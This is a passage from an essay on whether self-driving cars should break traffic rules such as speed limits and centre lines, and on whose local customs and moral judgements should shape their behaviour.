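Other philosophers argue that common practice should not set those weights. If human and automated driving have to become more alike, they say, both should follow whichever behaviour is lawful and morally better. They also object that traffic laws have democratic backing, and that an unelected company in effect repeals a law when it programs its whole fleet to ignore it because most drivers do.

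Gerdes has since moved closer to this view. In 2016 he and Thornton warned that people might not accept cars that applied the law too rigidly. In a 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, he said he would let a car break the traffic code only to avoid a collision. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes co-wrote, starts from the observation that people expect mobility, safety and obedience to the code from these cars, and that in exceptional cases they can't have all three.

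A human driver who breaks a rule for a good reason may have to show that no lawful option would have avoided the danger, that she broke the rule no more than necessary, and that she is willing to answer for it. Ordinary speeding fails the first condition because it avoids no danger. It also makes a crash more harmful. A car at 36 mph has 44 per cent more kinetic energy than one at 30 mph, and a person who steps out in front of it has not agreed to the added risk.

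The best case for letting a self-driving car speed is that a slow car in fast traffic can be a hazard. One of Suryana's experts would let a car match the traffic around it where keeping to the limit increased the risk, and Gerdes and Thornton cite a 2014 report that Google had programmed its cars to do so. This argument is plausible for a car joining a freeway but much weaker as a general policy, because a fleet that matches the traffic makes speeding more normal, whereas keeping to the limit also slows some of the drivers behind.

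Crossing a line to give a cyclist room is easier to defend than speeding. The line is meant to prevent head-on collisions, and a car that can see enough empty road creates little danger of one. A speeding car can't check for the people it endangers in the same way. Obeying the line while overtaking could even be worse for the cyclist. Suppose the lane is 3.3 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the first metre and the car is 2 metres wide. If the car stays in the lane, it passes the cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare.

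But the car needs to cross the line only to pass the cyclist, and it could stay behind him instead. Crossing therefore fails the strict test too, unless the cyclist swerves and the car has to avoid him. The purpose of the line and the small size of the breach favour crossing. The fact that crossing is common adds very little, since speeding is common too.

The better remedy is to change the law, as Britain has for slow cyclists. An exception in the law gives every company's cars the same permission, and other drivers can look it up. Legislators can't foresee every fallen tree, though, so the software will keep some discretion. That discretion is easier to accept if the car uses it rarely and the company has to justify each use afterwards.

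### Whose moral sense

Some differences between places are only matters of custom. One of Suryana's experts observed that Dutch and American cyclists may care equally about avoiding harm but behave differently at a pedestrian crossing. A company can handle such differences with local settings, as it does for driving on the left. Local settings work less well for late merging, which drivers in some places consider cheating.

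Moral judgements also differ widely between cultures, according to the Moral Machine, an online experiment cited by Suryana and colleagues about whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash. People from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, which is relevant to ordinary traffic. The games also showed a cultural difference, with Japanese players treating machines better than Americans did. These results make it likely that judgements of everyday driving vary between countries, but they do not show by how much, because neither experiment covered merging or narrow streets.

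People in a single city don't share one moral sense either. The drivers in Portland shared a habit that few of them would have defended, and the pedestrians they passed had no part in forming it. Another of Suryana's experts wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. Both cases are reasons not to design a car simply to drive like the locals. It should learn local customs to predict what other drivers will do, but someone still has to decide which customs it should follow.

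Himmelreich thinks a city or a society has to agree on the answers, because everyone there has to live with them. Companies now make many of these choices, and their paying customers are passengers rather than pedestrians. A city could set how fast robotaxis approach crosswalks, much as it sets the timing of traffic lights. San Francisco has little power to do this, because California regulates self-driving cars at the state level.
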